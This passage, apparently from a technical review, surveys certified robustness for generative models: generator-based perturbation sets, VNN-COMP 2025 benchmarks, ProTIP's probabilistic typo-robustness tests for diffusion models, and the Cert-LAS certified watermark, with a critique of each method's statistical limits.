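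Adding generated images to the training data can increase the certified share. In a test on MNIST at δ = 0.1, it rose from 62.4% with ordinary training to 86.6%. But if the same generator supplies both the training images and the perturbation set, the classifier may partly have learned that generator's peculiarities.

### Controllers that see through a camera

The Lyapunov proofs described earlier covered systems with up to eight variables, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels. A generator can get around this difference by producing the image the camera would capture in a given state. The controller chooses an action from that image, so the combined network takes a state as input and outputs an action.

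Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It joins an image generator to the aircraft's controller in one network with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark divides the inputs into regions and gives each region a simple linear formula for the controller's output. Verification tools must prove that the true output stays within a stated margin of the formula.

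If engineers succeed in every region, they can replace the network with the formulas and treat the margin as a disturbance when they analyse the aircraft's motion. The result still depends on the generator, whose two latent numbers can't represent every shadow, puddle or parked vehicle that a real camera might capture.

Another benchmark in the competition directly tests a generator that draws the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance. Four random numbers control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. For every combination of inputs within small ranges, the tools must prove that the estimate stays within a slightly wider range than the requested distances. For example, requests between 19.9 and 20.1 metres might have to produce estimates between 19.5 and 20.5.

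The images measure 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The networks, some of which are Transformers, have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, which is large for formal verification. The small number of inputs makes verification easier, because a verifier can split five input ranges instead of thousands of neurons.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN had the best result on this benchmark, or tied for it. The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scores the others in proportion. When the organizers allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received all 1,600 points available for the 16 benchmarks in the main track, and NeuralSAT came second with 1,360. A tool can get full marks without solving every case. The 16 benchmarks also include the aircraft benchmark and one in which a generator slants handwritten digits.

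All these generators produce an image in a single pass through the network. Diffusion models, which most people now use to generate images, take many passes through much larger networks.

### Real images that the generator cannot draw

Such a certificate covers only images the generator can produce. If the training photographs contained no dense fog, the generator probably can't produce it, and the proof wouldn't cover a car that drives into dense fog.

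Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much the choice of generator matters by training two generators on separate halves of a large collection of digits. The two gave nearly the same results for every classifier, which suggests that chance differences in the training data matter little. But because both halves came from the same collection, both generators would lack any style of writing missing from it.

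Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but they point out that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator made the mistake. This helps find unrealistic images but not missing ones. A successful proof produces no counterexample, so it wouldn't reveal that the generator had left out dense fog.

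One way to narrow the gap is to have the proof also cover small pixel changes to each generated image. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a well-trained generator, most real altered images lie within some small distance β of an image it can produce. A proof covering all pixel changes up to size β would therefore include those real images. It would be harder to complete, and it would require establishing β for the images the system receives in use.

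The main argument for using generators is that a pixel budget, a limit on how much the pixels may change, rarely covers changes such as rotation. According to *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021), even turning a face 5 degrees to the left can change the pixels more than certified training can cover with reasonable accuracy. A budget large enough for the turn would also include many pictures that no longer show the same face.

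The argument is strongest for natural changes, such as weather or a turning head. A deliberate attacker can also use images that the generator can't produce. Adding faint noise to a photograph usually creates an image that isn't on any latent line, so a classifier with a perfect certificate for turning heads may still be vulnerable to such noise.

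## Text-to-image diffusion models, statistical guarantees and certified watermarks

Unlike the single-pass generators in the previous section, diffusion models turn random noise into a picture step by step, and the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the guarantees for these models are narrow. One concerns the chance that a typing error in the prompt affects the pictures, and another whether an owner can recognize a stolen copy of the model.

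### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real pictures and teach a network to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a small part of the prediction, and repeats. If x is the current picture and n the predicted noise, one step produces

(x − cn)/√α + σe,

where e is fresh Gaussian noise, and c, α and σ are fixed in advance for each step. With α = 0.98 and c = 0.028, a pixel value of 1 with a predicted noise of 0.8 becomes about 0.988 before the model adds fresh noise.

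A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which the network uses in its attention layers at every pass. The queries come from the picture, and the keys and values come from the prompt, so each part of the picture can use information from the relevant words. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, x is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the final x into pixels.

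Bound propagation would have to follow this whole chain. If the bounds widened by 10% per pass, an uncertainty of one brightness step would cover the full range of 255 after 59 passes, or after eight if they doubled each time. Real bounds would probably widen faster, because even three-layer Transformers lost most of their certified radius, and each pass goes through dozens of layers. Stable Diffusion's main network has about 860 million parameters, compared with at most 68 million in the car-camera benchmark.

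*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) treats the whole chain as a single function with a Lipschitz constant. Its results about which distributions such models can produce require only that the constant be finite, but a useful certificate needs a small one.

Repeated steps loosen the bounds even with a simpler generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a single-pass generator to draw a controller's camera view, then bounds the states the system could reach over several steps. The generator's random latent numbers widened the range of every pixel, and the errors accumulated quickly. The computed sets of states were 2 to 637 times as large as those from an image model without random latent numbers.

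As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a worst-case bound on the pictures a full-size text-to-image model generates. For diffusion models that generate plans instead of pictures, researchers have used verification tools to find latent inputs that provably lead to acceptable plans. Center smoothing doesn't need layer-by-layer bounds, but its default of a million model runs would take more than 11 days at one second per picture.

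### Testing whether typing errors change the pictures

*Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveys 98 papers and lists only one that verifies robustness, *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the survey. ProTIP estimates the chance that a random change to a prompt leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged, a form of probabilistic robustness.

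The changes are typing errors in 10% or 20% of the words, such as "daog" for "dog". Some errors change the meaning, such as "bell" for "ball", and the model should then draw something else. To exclude these, ProTIP discards any changed prompt whose embedding is too far from the original's. The embeddings come from CLIP, a pair of networks that give a picture and a text similar embeddings if the text describes the picture.

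Comparing two distributions of pictures directly is difficult, so ProTIP compares scores instead. It generates pictures from the original and changed prompts, then uses CLIP to give each picture a single score for how well it matches the original prompt. A statistical test then checks whether the changed prompt's pictures score lower.

Generating pictures is slow, so ProTIP tests each change in up to five rounds and stops early if the result is clear. Each round uses about 12 new pictures per prompt. After the first round, ProTIP labels the change harmful if the changed prompt's average score is more than 2.18 standard errors below the original's, and harmless if it is at least 0.15 standard errors above. Otherwise it continues, with thresholds that move closer together each round. If the change has no real effect, the test uses 45 pictures on average, out of a maximum of 118. For one prompt,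 ProTIP labelled 347 of 400 changes harmless, 246 of them after the first round.

This test is narrower than the definition it implements. If a typo in the prompt made the model draw every dog as a poodle, the distribution of images would change, but the scores might not fall.

The test also misclassifies some changes. Zhang and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 5% of harmless changes and to miss 30% of changes that lower the score by half a standard deviation. If 60% of changes are harmless and the other 40% cause a drop of that size, ProTIP would label 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69% of changes harmless, however many it tested. Its confidence bounds therefore apply to the share of changes that pass the test, which can be higher than the share that are harmless.

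### How many changes a guarantee requires

Suppose 900 of 1,000 random changes are labelled harmless, and all the labels are correct. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average, gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/2,000), or about 0.043, at 95% confidence, so the true share of harmless changes is at least about 0.857.

This calculation requires choosing the number of changes in advance. Someone who checks the bound after every change and stops as soon as it reaches a target has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. ProTIP therefore uses a wider margin that holds at every stopping point,

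√([0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/σ)/1.8]/n),

where n is the number of changes tested and 1 − σ is the confidence. For 900 out of 1,000, this lowers the guaranteed share to about 0.82.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, using captions from a public photo collection as prompts. They aimed for a guaranteed share of 0.8. For one prompt, version 1.5 reached that target after 70 to 100 changes when 10% of the words had errors, but failed when 20% did. Version 1.4 was less robust than version 1.5. Correcting the spelling before generating pictures helped, and the tool Autocorrect worked best over 36 prompts.

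However, the formula can't produce some of these passes. In one test, ProTIP reached the target after 78 changes. With 78 changes, the margin is above 0.22 at any confidence level, so the guarantee would be below 0.8 even if all of them were harmless. The reported number is possible with base-10 logarithms, which the paper's appendix uses, but the theorem requires natural ones. At 95% confidence, reaching 0.8 takes at least 146 changes if all are harmless, and about 1,300 if 87% are, which would require roughly 30,000 pictures for a single prompt. A separate check with 1,000 changes supported the pass after 78, so the models may still meet the target, but the early passes don't have the stated confidence.

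### Why a high share does not stop an attacker

An attacker can search for a harmful change and use it every time, rather than using a random one. If a tenth of the changes are harmful, trying 20 at random finds at least one with a probability of 88%. ProTIP's own test would identify the harmful ones.

A much higher share wouldn't solve this problem. A 41-letter prompt has 1,025 variants with one letter replaced. If 99.9% of them were harmless, about one harmful variant would remain, and an attacker could find it by trying them all. The share is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users' typing errors will spoil a picture, provided the random errors resemble real ones.

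*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) also relies on random draws, in this case of the noise from which generation starts. Its method helps decide who made a disputed picture, and the paper claims that the probability of a chance match is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. Nobody can generate enough pictures to check this directly. The paper fits a distribution to 1,024 samples and checks the fit at a probability of 2⁻¹⁷, using 131,072 samples. The claimed probability is more than eight billion times smaller than the one checked, so the guarantee depends on the fitted distribution remaining accurate far beyond the data.

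### A watermark with a certified radius

Owners of an image model may also want to prove that someone has copied the model itself. A thief can alter the weights to remove any identifying mark, so a worst-case guarantee is valuable. In *Cert-LAS* (May 2026), Qi, Li and colleagues present what they describe as the first certified watermark for text-to-image diffusion models.

One watermarking method trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that its pictures of cats still look like cats to people, but a private classifier tends to label them as dogs. The classifier, an unmodified copy of the model, adds noise to a picture and chooses the label whose prompt gives the better prediction of that noise. In one test, the classifier gave the watermark's label to all of the marked model's pictures and 12.5% of an unmarked model's. The owner could claim a match if more than 42.6% of a model's pictures received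 that label.

The certificate comes from weight-space smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the model's weights instead of its input. Earlier researchers had used it for watermarks in small classifiers. The verifier makes many noisy copies of the suspect model, generates pictures with each, and finds the share of each copy's pictures that get the watermark's label. It then averages these shares across the copies. The proof bounds this average the same way policy smoothing bounds a mean reward.

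Suppose at least 90% of the pictures get the label in 99% of the noisy copies. If a thief changes the weights by a distance of 1.48 times the noise level, the 99% can fall to Φ(2.33 − 1.48), or about 80%. The average share is still at least 0.9 × 80% = 72%, well above the threshold.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, changes some layers much more than others. Qi and colleagues measure these changes in a short trial run and give each layer noise in proportion to how far its weights moved, while keeping the overall noise level at 0.01. If two layers were the same size and one moved three times as far as the other, their noise levels would be about 0.0134 and 0.0045. A radius of 1.48 would then allow a change of length 0.020 in only the layer that moved more, or 0.007 in only the other. The certificate is therefore weaker against an attacker who concentrates on layers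 that fine-tuning barely changes.

The measured radius was 1.48, compared with 0.81 for a baseline with the same noise level in every layer. The watermark had little effect on image quality. The FID score, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 25.23 to 25.91. Training took 2.2 hours on four graphics processors.

### How the radius compares with fine-tuning

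The radius of 1.48 is in units of the noise level, so at a noise level of 0.01 it corresponds to a change of length 0.015 over all the weights together. The removal tests used changes 14 to 54 times that length. The table shows how often the watermark was detectable after these attacks, at a false alarm rate of one in a million. SleeperMark is an earlier watermark without a certificate.

| Length of the weight change | Cert-LAS, with noise during verification | Cert-LAS, without noise | SleeperMark |
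|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 86.1% |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 96.5% | 0% | 0% |

These results are good, but the certificate covers none of them. The table also uses a sensitive test based on the classifier's confidence, whereas the certificate concerns its labels. When the test used labels, verification succeeded only about 67% of the time after a change of length 0.8.

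Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves the certified region almost immediately. Qi and colleagues don't report how far it moves the weights in total, but the first step of Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by about the learning rate. With 860 million weights and the learning rate of 0.00001 from their trial run, that step would have a length of about 0.29 (0.00001 × √860,000,000). This is roughly 20 times the certified length, and fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

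The watermark nevertheless survived fine-tuning in practice, with a detection rate of at least 99.1% after 2,000 steps on each of four image datasets. Fine-tuning doesn't try to remove the watermark, so it does less damage than a deliberate attack with the same number of steps. These tests, rather than the proof, are the evidence that the watermark survives realistic changes.

The certificate also requires access to the suspect model's weights, because the verifier adds noise to them. Qi and colleagues imagine a trusted authority obtaining a copy, for example through a legal request. If the thief only offers the model through a website, the owner has to verify it without noise. The watermark still survived fine-tuning in that setting, but the table shows that a deliberate change of length 0.2 removed it completely. A thief could also train a new network on the stolen model's pictures, and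 no limit on weight changes covers that case.

### Removing noise before a classifier

Diffusion models also appear in certified defences for image classifiers, but these certificates do not cover generated images. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on the noisy copies of an image used in randomized smoothing. A diffusion model has learned to remove this kind of noise, so a defender can use it to clean each copy before classification.

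The smoothing proof works for any classifier, so it applies to the diffusion model and the classifier combined. It doesn't require a bound on the diffusion model's output, so the model's size and number of passes don't prevent a certificate. A larger model or more passes do require more computation, because the diffusion model has to clean every noisy copy. As with any smoothed classifier, the certificate guarantees only that the majority label stays the same.

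Cleaning an image without the smoothing vote gives no such guarantee. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion model to remove an attacker's changes, and proves that the cleaned image is likely to be close to the original input. Guaranteeing the label would also require a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image that close to the original. The proof assumes that the network follows the ideal formula for removing noise, which a trained network only approximates.
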